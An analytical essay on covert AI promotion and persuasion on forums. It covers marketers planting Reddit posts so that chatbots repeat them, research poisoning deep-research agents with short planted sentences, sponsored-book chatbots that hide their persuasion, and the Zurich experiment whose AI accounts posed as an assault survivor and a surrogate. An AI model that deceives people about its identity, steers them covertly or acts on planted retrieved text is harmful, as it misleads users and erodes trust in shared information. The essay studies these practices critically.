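Hiding the sponsor of a recommendation plausibly doesn't wrong someone who truly doesn't care who is behind it. An operator who posts in public can't rely on this, because the same post reaches people who do care and the operator can't tell the two groups apart. It also isn't always clear what the operator gains by hiding the sponsor, since the labels in this experiment barely changed what people chose. The covert test of AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum may well have wronged people without causing them any measured loss.

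### How planted reviews weaken honest ones

Shared damage is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a hive monitor is equally likely to be good or bad, and that honest reviewers recommend a good one 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Then 100 honest reviews of good monitors and 100 of bad ones would include 100 recommendations, 80 of them for good monitors. A reader who sees a recommendation can therefore be 80% confident that the monitor is good.

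Now suppose that 30% of reviewers are planted and always recommend. Out of 100 reviews of good monitors, 86 are recommendations, 30 from plants and 56 from the 70 honest reviewers. Out of 100 reviews of bad monitors, 44 are recommendations, 30 from plants and 14 from honest reviewers. A reader who sees a recommendation can now be only 86 ÷ (86 + 44), or about 66%, confident that the monitor is good.

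| Planted reviewers | Good monitors recommended | Bad monitors recommended | Confidence after one recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 82% | 28% | 75% |
| 30% | 86% | 44% | 66% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 52% |

Readers who don't know about the plants are still 80% confident and will buy too many bad monitors. Readers who do know have the right level of confidence, so nobody has deceived them, but they learn much less from each recommendation. When 30% of reviewers are plants, these readers need two independent recommendations to reach 79% confidence. Honest reviewers suffer as well, because readers can't tell their recommendations from the planted ones.

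Plants never write unfavourable reviews, so one such review still lowers confidence in the monitor to 20%. But unfavourable reviews become rarer, falling from 80% to 56% of the reviews of a bad monitor.

The damage depends on planted reviewers recommending good and bad products alike. If only the makers of good monitors used them, a recommendation would justify slightly more confidence than before, about 81% instead of 80%. Suspicion alone can also cause the damage. If members believe that 30% of reviewers are planted when none are, a recommendation will leave them 66% confident that a monitor is good, when they should be 80% confident.

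*Real Fakes* argues that fakes can undermine knowledge even when they leave true beliefs alone. Tom correctly believes that his monitor is good. But Dana would have praised it just as warmly if it had been bad, so her post gave him no good reason for that belief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that manipulative AI content could have the same effect on a larger scale by eroding public trust in information systems.

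In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) is sceptical of the more catastrophic predictions about faked video. He argues that people's trust in recordings depends on social norms as well as on the images, and that manipulated photographs are an old problem. Forums also have norms, such as disclosure rules and the reputations of long-standing members. Where these work, a recommendation from someone members have known for ten years keeps its value, and most of the damage falls on honest newcomers. These norms offer less protection against an agent that, for example, discusses bees on a forum for a year before it mentions a product.

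### Five questions about each aim

Wrongs are hard to measure, although some are graver than others. Susser and colleagues worry more about influence that exploits a particular person's weaknesses, and they think political decisions need stronger protection than purchases. Losses and shared damage are easier to compare, and five questions help to do it for each hidden aim:

1. Who bears the loss? It isn't always the person who believed the post. Dana's recommendation may cost Tom his money, a rival manufacturer a sale and honest reviewers their credibility.
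2. How large is the loss per person? A few seconds spent skipping an irrelevant link is a loss, and so is an emptied bank account.
3. How many people does it reach? Two dollars lost by each of 10,000 people adds up to the same sum as one person's savings of 20,000 dollars, but few would call the two equally bad. Size and reach therefore need separate answers.
4. Can anyone undo it? Tom can return a monitor. He can't make a stranger forget his address, and his vote still counts after he learns who paid for the argument that persuaded him.
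5. How good is the evidence? A count of covert posts shows what operators attempted, while a loss requires evidence of what readers did as a result and whether it left them worse off. El-Sayed and colleagues note that even this can vary from person to person. An AI that persuades people to track calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight.

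## Covert product promotion

Covert promotion has the most obvious motive of the four hidden aims. People trust a customer with nothing to gain more than they trust a company describing its own product, so companies have long had a reason to fake customer endorsements. These can be written by hand, but language models make them cheaper to produce. Sellers also have a new reason to post them, because chatbots now answer shoppers' questions partly by repeating what people say on forums.

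### How a product gets into a thread

A campaign for Dana's hive monitor would begin well before she mentions it. Readers distrust new accounts that promote a brand, and spam filters may flag them. Marketers therefore "warm up" an account, which PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) describes as posting on unrelated topics before promoting anything. To save time, a seller can buy an old account instead, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

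The account then needs a thread where a recommendation would look natural. One way to find one is to wait for somebody to ask for advice. ReplyGuy, an early AI tool covered in 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*, automated this. The customer entered a company name and web address, and the tool suggested keywords, looked for matching posts on Reddit and Twitter, and replied to them.

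The seller can also post the question itself. A moderator of r/Biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, gave the example of "Is all the hype around Vitamin D actually worth it?" Nearly every member has an opinion on that, so the thread fills up quickly. Accounts working for a brand can then mention it among the genuine replies.

The recommendation itself is usually phrased modestly. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes a thread in which somebody asked about a particular skin spray. An account called Primary-Taro4254 replied that it hadn't tried that brand and couldn't compare, but had been using a similar spray from Honeydew Labs and liked it. It mentioned calmer skin, the concentration of the active ingredient and an eczema charity's approval. Admitting ignorance about the first product made the praise for the second sound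 honest. But the account had posted similar praise in other skincare communities and in threads about unrelated products. A member noticed and warned the others, and the moderators began holding back every post that named the brand. Honeydew Labs didn't answer The Verge's questions, and nobody has established who ran the account or whether a person wrote its posts.

A seller can also wait longer to promote the product. The r/Biohackers moderator believes that the makers of an app for tracking peptide doses started a thread in which a seemingly worried person asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from the app. The poster added a link only after the replies had built up, "since people keep asking". The moderator told 404 Media that bots had also written some of the comments.

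The last step is to buy votes, because Reddit shows popular posts and comments to more people. Novaknown found a seller charging two cents an upvote and calculated that about 40 cents would buy enough upvotes to put a planted post in the range that chatbots quote. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Some of the money spent on votes is therefore presumably wasted.

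A language model saves the most labour in the early steps. Writing months of harmless remarks for fifty accounts would be tedious for a human marketer and cost a good deal in wages. One company, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts". This sales pitch is evidence of what companies are selling, but it is little evidence of what works. PPC Land also reports that some campaigns pay real people to post. The known cases therefore show that sellers plant posts on Reddit, but not what share of those posts AI agents plant.

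### Posts meant for chatbots

Suppose Tom asks a chatbot which hive monitor to buy. The chatbot may search the web and base its answer on some of the results. If one of those is a thread in which Dana praises her monitor, the chatbot may recommend it and add that beekeepers on Reddit like it. Readers of the thread are protected because they can check Dana's profile and read the reply from the member who found her suspicious, but Tom sees neither.

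Marketers call influencing such answers generative engine optimisation or AI-engine optimisation, by analogy with the older practice of raising pages in Google's results. Reddit is an obvious target. Google pays a reported 60 million dollars a year for access to its posts, and OpenAI also has a licence. In May 2026, ChatGPT, Perplexity and two of Google's AI tools cited Reddit more often than any other site, according to data that the marketing-software company Semrush compiled for The Verge.

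In late May, the moderators of r/Biohackers told members that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were using the community for this purpose. Koebler (2026) publicized the case in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some, such as insulin, are approved medicines. Researchers have tested others only in animals, and sellers offer those to people who want more muscle or younger skin.

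The moderators objected to agencies that study which threads chatbots prefer, produce such threads, and place brand names in them at chosen points. They did not object to all promotion, and one of them told 404 Media that ordinary word of mouth for a brand was "the way marketing should flow". The moderators also worried that sellers were reaching teenagers who hoped to grow taller. They stopped accepting separate posts about peptides and hormones and moved the subject into weekly threads. This change also inconveniences honest members, and it does not affect old threads that AI companies have already collected.

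Some marketers discuss the practice openly. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report from July, quotes Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM creates Reddit content so that chatbots will cite its clients. She said that ChatGPT had cited some posts within a day of their creation and that Reddit had since taken some of the same posts down. She keeps publishing so that there is always something new to cite. Some of her clients in niche industries also got cited after they created their own Reddit communities and became the moderators, a role that includes removing promotional posts.

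It is hard to tell how fast covert promotion is growing. Reddit says it caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in early 2026, but it says this number rose because detection improved and that spam as a whole did not increase much.

The second audience can also disappear quickly, so a seller may spend months planting posts for a chatbot that then stops using them. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit supplied 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers in late July and early August, then 0.52% in mid-August. Promptwatch, which collected the figures, warned that a fault in its data collection could explain part of the drop. It measured smaller falls of 11% and 31% in two of Google's AI products over the same period.

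### The 13-word experiment

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. They found that differently worded questions on one topic kept leading the agents to the same few forum pages. Someone who wants to influence the answers therefore doesn't have to guess what people will ask, and adding text to one of those pages may be enough.

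To test this without posting false content on the real web, the researchers placed software between the agents and the search engine. Whenever a chosen page appeared in the search results, the software added a sentence of about 13 words promoting something that does not exist. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents. In one example, the software added a recommendation for "Sol Azteca", an invented restaurant, to a search result from a forum about food in Austin. The agent's report then described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited the forum.

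The chosen page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports named the invented product or business. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of 22% to 37%.

The figure of 13 words overstates how easy the agents were to mislead. Reddit blocks simple attempts to download its pages, so the agents normally saw only the search engine's extract of about 25 words, and the planted sentence made up roughly a third of what they saw from that page. In a second test, the researchers gave the agents whole threads, after adding about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. The addition made up at most 4% of the text that the agents retrieved, but they still named the invented product in 18% to 31% of all reports.

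Some products were much harder to plant than others. When the altered page came up in the 13-word test, an invented roadside-assistance service got into 45% to 100% of the reports, while an invented cryptocurrency got into at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. They also tried one agent on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, after moderators of one such forum reported real attempts of this kind. In 46 of its reports (10%), the agent recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

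The three agents in the experiment all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than the ones in current chatbots. A stronger model might be harder to fool. The experiment did not test the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, which made the research widely known in June 2026, presented it as a finding about them. For the commercial tools, the researchers could only count citations. Pages written by users made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but three out of 748 from OpenAI's equivalent. The planted text also stayed in place throughout the test, whereas a moderator might have deleted it from a real forum.

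Moderators can't do much about a single sentence, though. As Zhang told 404 Media, real people recommend restaurants too, and a forum can hardly forbid that. He thinks the AI companies should fix the problem, because their agents give a random comment almost the same weight as a government website.

### Selling books by chatbot

An agent may name a product in a report without leading anyone to buy it. The best evidence on whether hidden promotion changes people's choices comes from the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers picked a book and could then swap it for a dollar.

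The shop offered 5,495 titles from two lists of the decade's best books, at an average price of $7.40. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page, and the other four talked to a chatbot. The chatbot ran on five models in turn: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

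| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Fall in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About 5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points |
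| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% | About 5 points |

Neither placing sponsored books first nor replacing the search page with a chat made much difference. The effect was large when the chatbot argued for particular books. This effect did not differ significantly between the five models, so it probably isn't specific to one company's product.

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. The chatbot that tried to escape notice still got nearly twice as many people to pick a sponsored book as the search page did, but it fell about 20 percentage points short of the chatbot that simply tried to persuade. That last comparison is slightly less secure because the two chatbots ran a few weeks apart, in January and February 2026. But the covert chatbot also did about 15 points worse than the labelled one, which ran in the same week.

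The loss seems to come from the instruction to be subtle, which toned down the pitch. Hiding the sponsorship doesn't explain it, because the people in the 61.2% group weren't told about the sponsorship either. The unrestrained chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, while the covert chatbot wrote only 29 more. The covert chatbot also did less to connect sponsored books with the reader's tastes, and unlike the unrestrained one, it mostly avoided giving the other books flat, dull descriptions. Differences like these account statistically for over 90% of the gap, but the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so they can't be certain that the tactics caused it.

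Attaching caveats to the other books was the tactic most closely linked to success, followed by describing those books flatly. Lavish praise for sponsored books was so common that the study could not detect whether it helped. Outright false claims were rare and about three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. A person who checked every statement the chatbot made would therefore have caught very little.

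Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the shop had favoured. "Detection accuracy" is the proportion of the named books that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. When the chatbot simply tried to persuade, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but the books they named were sponsored about 80% of the time. The low scores therefore mostly reflect people who suspected nothing. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, reach a similar conclusion from their own study of undisclosed advertising, although many of their participants did say that the AI had affected their decisions.

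The share of people who kept their book instead of taking the dollar did not differ significantly between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, because people it had steered valued their books as much as people who chose freely did. That conclusion seems too strong, because more than 60% of people in every condition preferred one dollar to a book that sold for several, so most cared little about the book they had picked. Steering someone between two books they hardly want is presumably easier than steering them between two 200-dollar hive monitors.

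The software had also chosen the sponsored books at random from lists of popular titles, so they were as good as the others on average, and readers had no particular reason to be disappointed. The result therefore provides very little evidence about sellers with bad products.

The fall after debriefing suggests that people minded the persuasion more than the sponsorship. The search page had also favoured sponsored books without disclosing it, but the fall there was small and not significant. The fall was largest in the three groups where a chatbot had argued for the sponsored books.

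### From a private chat to a public thread

Dana would have a harder job than the chatbot in some respects. The chatbot chose which books to show and described all of them, so it could undersell the competition without anybody objecting. The experiment's two most effective tactics depended on this kind of control, which Dana lacks. On a forum, other members also describe rival products, and some of them own those products. If Dana says a rival monitor gets mixed reports, somebody who has used one for three winters can disagree.

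The chatbot could also find out what one person liked and tailor its pitch. Dana can tailor a reply to whoever started the thread, but hundreds of others may read it, and a member who looks up her old posts can see whether she says the same thing to everybody. Everyone in the experiment had come to choose a book, whereas most people who read a thread about winter losses are not about to buy anything.

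In other ways, Dana's job would be easier. People who use a shop's chatbot know they are talking to a machine and might guess that the shop wants to sell them something. Dana's readers think she is another beekeeper, and she claims to have used the product, which no chatbot could plausibly do. She can return to the subject over many months, and her operator can use other accounts to agree with her and buy votes to move her reply to the top. The experiment covered a single session with one seller and tested none of these advantages.

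We therefore can't use its percentages to predict how many forum readers Dana would persuade, or even tell whether they are too high or too low. The general pattern seems more likely to hold. A restrained recommendation can still change choices while very few people notice it, but a seller who wants to go unnoticed has to give up some persuasive power.

Disclosure labels did the sponsor little harm in the experiment, so some sellers might accept open promotion instead. The Verge reports that moderators of r/indieheads, a Reddit music community, found four accounts in a week that they believed secretly belonged to record labels. The moderators then set up a scheme that lets record labels take part under their own names, and dozens have joined.

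### What buyers lose

Research on fake product reviews gives the closest available estimate of the financial loss from covert promotion. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had 10,000 people in the UK shop on an imitation of Amazon. Each chose among five equally priced products, one worse than the rest and one better. Shoppers who saw fake praise for the worst product were more likely to choose it, and the estimated loss was about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Educating shoppers about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%.

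On a 200-dollar hive monitor, a loss of 12 cents in the dollar comes to 24 dollars. This is only a rough guide to what Dana might cost her readers, because the fake praise in that experiment always went to the worst product. The loss depends on how many people the promotion diverts and how much worse off each of them ends up, so they lose nothing if her monitor is as good as the one they would have bought. Suppose her monitor is worth 50 dollars less to them, and she diverts 18 of every 100 people choosing a monitor, which is the gap between the covert chatbot and the search page in the bookshop experiment. Those 18 people lose 900 dollars in total, or an average of 9 dollars for each of the 100.

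It would help to know whether covert promotion mostly serves bad products. That seems plausible, because a company whose customers already praise it has less need to invent praise. But an unknown firm that makes a good monitor may not have any customers yet, so it could be tempted to invent praise too.

Money is also a poor measure of some of these losses. Someone who injects a peptide because of a planted post can't undo the injection, and a chatbot may repeat the recommendation to people who would never have visited r/Biohackers. No figures exist for how many people have bought peptides or been harmed because of such posts.

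Planted reviews also hurt honest reviews and the sellers who rely on them. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that lesser-known brands are often the worst offenders, and that she has become more suspicious of small brands in general, though she would like to see more of them. Her community once helped small brands find a following, and she doubts that a newcomer could succeed there that way now.

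All of these estimates come from other settings. Nobody appears to have measured how much an AI agent's posts on a forum for people raised a product's sales, or what the buyers lost.

### The US rule on fake reviews

In the United States, a company that promotes its product through an invented customer is probably breaking the law, whether a person or a program writes the post. The main rule against this is the Consumer Reviews Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has applied since 21 October 2024. It bans creating, buying or spreading reviews and testimonials from people who never used the product, and offering rewards for reviews that must be positive or negative, according to Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule*. It also bans undisclosed reviews by company insiders and their relatives, the suppression of negative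 reviews, and supposedly independent review sites that the company controls, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Each violation can cost up to 53,088 dollars.

Dana's post looks like a fake testimonial under this rule, since she isn't a real beekeeper and has never used a monitor. Her bought votes may break it too, because it forbids misrepresenting how much influence an account has on social media. The case of a real beekeeper who didn't mention getting a monitor for free would fall more naturally under the FTC's older Endorsement Guides, which Keller and Heckman's *FTC Warns 10 Companies Comply Consumer Review Rule* describes as guidance on reviews and testimonials in advertising, including on social media. The newer rule deals specifically with fakes and lets the FTC seek civil penalties.

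If a court counted each post as a violation, forty posts by Dana could cost her operator more than 2 million dollars. So far, the FTC has brought few public cases. Its first public step under the rule was to send warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, without finding anyone liable.

The case most like Dana's came in April 2026, when the FTC announced a proposed order against the makers of TruHeight, a supplement they had marketed as making children and teenagers taller. Most of the complaint was about unproven claims for the product, but according to Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars*, the FTC also accused the company of rewarding five-star reviews, having employees write fake ones, and creating fake social media profiles to post praise. The profiles posted on the company's own pages, where readers have some reason to be wary, rather than in an independent forum.

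In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which had allegedly posed as a local repair business in many places while employing no technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes claims that the owners, employees and their relatives wrote five-star reviews, that the firm bought more, and that it used photographs of real people to make them convincing. The FTC says the fake reviews diluted genuine one-star reviews from customers. If the allegations are true, some buyers paid for repairs that never happened, and so lost far more than 12 cents on the dollar.

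Some broader cases have also involved reviews. Newsroom America reported that in October 2026 a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of defrauding victims of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) with false promises of help and deceptive reviews. The following month, the retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over complaints that included suppressing negative reviews.

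None of these cases was about an AI agent that joined a discussion. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which made AI writing tools, of offering one that generated consumer reviews, and the company settled. But the FTC later reopened the case on its own initiative and cancelled the order, a move DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare. At least for now, enforcement targets businesses that use fake reviews, not the makers of tools that can write them.

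Responsibility is less clear when a chatbot repeats Dana's recommendation to someone who never saw the forum, because her operator wrote the lie but the AI company's product passed it on. A German court has ruled that Google can be liable for the content of its AI-generated search summaries.

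## One hidden agent in a political argument

A hidden agent can push a political opinion much as it pushes a product, by replying to one person in one thread. The best-known test of how well this works took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of nearly four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to the author of any reply that makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts that tried to earn deltas.

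The accounts argued against whatever view somebody had posted instead of promoting one political position. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive a hidden agent can be, but didn't show how a propagandist would use one.

### How the Zurich experiment worked

The researchers, who have never been named publicly, described their method in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* Each new post went through six steps:

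1. A language model with web access screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, which some of the models lacked.
2. The software randomly assigned the post to one of three versions of the AI, balancing them by topic and readability.
3. For the personalised version only, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
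4. The AI wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. A language model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

The generic and personalised versions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For the "community aligned" version, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas.

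The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The team then discarded every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Version | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and guesses about its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | The post and training on past successes | 9% | 5–14% |
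| Human baseline | | 3% | 2–3% |

### What the success rates show

The software assigned posts to the three versions at random, so the comparison between them is fairly sound. The personalised and generic versions did almost equally well, so there is no sign that profiling people helped. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

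The comparison with humans is much weaker. Human commenters weren't randomly assigned posts but chose which to answer and how much effort to make, and a one-line reply counted as much as a careful one. The AI also skipped posts about recent events, and the summary doesn't mention applying the same filter to the human comments. The team also compared its accounts with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the personalised version beat 99% of them. This excluded casual commenters, but the remaining users had still chosen which posts to answer. A fairer test would have been to pay people to answer a random share of the same posts.

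Losing 55% of the posts may also have inflated the success rate, because someone who deletes a post may have lost interest in the argument and so be unlikely to award a delta. If the three groups were equal in size and none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the overall success rate would fall from about 15% to 7%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, which gives a similar rate of 7.7%. This is still more than twice the human baseline, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

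People can also award a delta without changing their belief. In one of the researchers' examples, somebody argued for paying teachers more in subjects with a shortage, then awarded one delta to a commenter for raising "factors that I previously ignored". That person may still favour higher pay for physics teachers. The team never asked anyone about their views again. People who invite counter-arguments are also probably easier to persuade than people who don't.

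The accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another, arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, said it had worked as a surrogate mother. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The model classified 43% as claiming an identity in the first person and 65% as appealing to personal experience. Earlier research cited in the paper found that most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority, but the paper did not compare the accounts' comments with human comments from the same threads.

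These inventions make the result hard to interpret. A reader may have awarded a delta because the argument was good or because it seemed to come from a survivor. The experiment had no version in which the agent argued honestly, so it can't separate these two explanations.

According to the researchers, nobody on the forum ever suggested that an AI had written the comments, though some readers may have suspected it without saying so. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team started with 34 accounts and that the platform shadowbanned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the accounts' owners. It isn't clear how the platform's filters identified these accounts. The experiment continued for months with the other 13.

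### The argument over consent

The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators what they had done only after finishing, and the moderators told the users in April 2025.

In a statement reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They had chosen a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, as they wouldn't with a malicious agent.

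The moderators said they would have refused permission. They saw no need to experiment on people who had not agreed to it, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. The moderators had helped other researchers, but those researchers had asked first and had not manipulated anyone.

The researchers are right that a downloaded copy can't show whether a hidden agent goes unnoticed by real readers. That is a reason to hide the AI, but not to invent a rape survivor. Their instructions to the models are also hard to defend. According to The Decoder, the researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent, and told them not to worry about ethics or privacy. If a study's value to society excuses the deception, a weak comparison with humans is an ethical problem as well as a scientific one.

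The researchers said the university's ethics committee had approved the study. A university spokeswoman told Ho that the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but that its advice was not binding. The university later formally warned the project's leader. It judged the risks to users minimal and declined to block publication, but the team decided not to publish. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was making formal legal demands.

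Some critics worried more about the forum than about individual users. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. The AI could damage that trust even if it changed no one's mind, just as planted reviews make readers trust honest ones less.

### AI against human persuaders

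Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the randomised contest that the Zurich experiment lacked. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations, mostly about British policy questions, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

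Ordinary people recruited online shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points, 8.2 points less than the AI. The researchers then paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to prepare for about eight hours each. The debaters shifted views by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI. They were still 4.1 points behind after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

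The AI seems to have won because it produced more text. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

A covert agent on a forum still has part of this handicap, because a 300-word reply after one second would look suspicious. But forum users often write at length and don't expect an immediate answer. The Zurich comments had a median length of 226 words, and nobody appears to have found that odd. Human members can also spend an evening on a reply, which the debaters in a live chat could not do.

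People's opinions mostly returned to where they had started. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Opinions on policies and on candidates

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Personalisation added less than half a point on average, and training models to imitate earlier successful conversations brought no significant gain.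 Both findings fit the Zurich result.

A single message can still persuade people, which matters on forums because many exchanges there end after one reply. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages shifted opinions even on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

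Views of well-known candidates are harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages before the 2024 election with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare this with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

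The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. In the main version of the Canadian experiment, the share of people who said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with an AI that supported him. It rose by only 2.5 points when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence.

Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the American effect lasted for more than a month. They based this on whether the people whose views had moved most at first still showed some of that movement. When they directly compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups after a month, the difference in support for the candidates was no longer statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect any remaining effect, but the evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than it appears from the one-third estimate alone.

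### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

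Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model told to keep supplying facts may run out of accurate ones and start making false claims.

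Individual readers are poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Other forum members can correct a false claim, but the correction does little good if the original poster has already read the reply, awarded a delta and left.

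### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks instead. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Users knew they were talking to an AI and that they were in a study, but not what the chatbot had been instructed to do.

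After eight weeks, these users had moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Other participants, who had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the study, moved by 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote, the first shift would mean a gain of 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the second a gain of 21.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of users. But users who did see its arguments changed their views only about twice as much as the average, still far less than after one open conversation. The passages that mentioned basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately.

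A forum agent could find an opening more easily, because it can search for threads where people are already arguing about basic income. The Zurich accounts in effect did this by posting where people had asked for a debate. But the people in those threads care most about the subject, and their minds are often the hardest to change. A few remarks made in other discussions would probably achieve as little as the chatbot's did.

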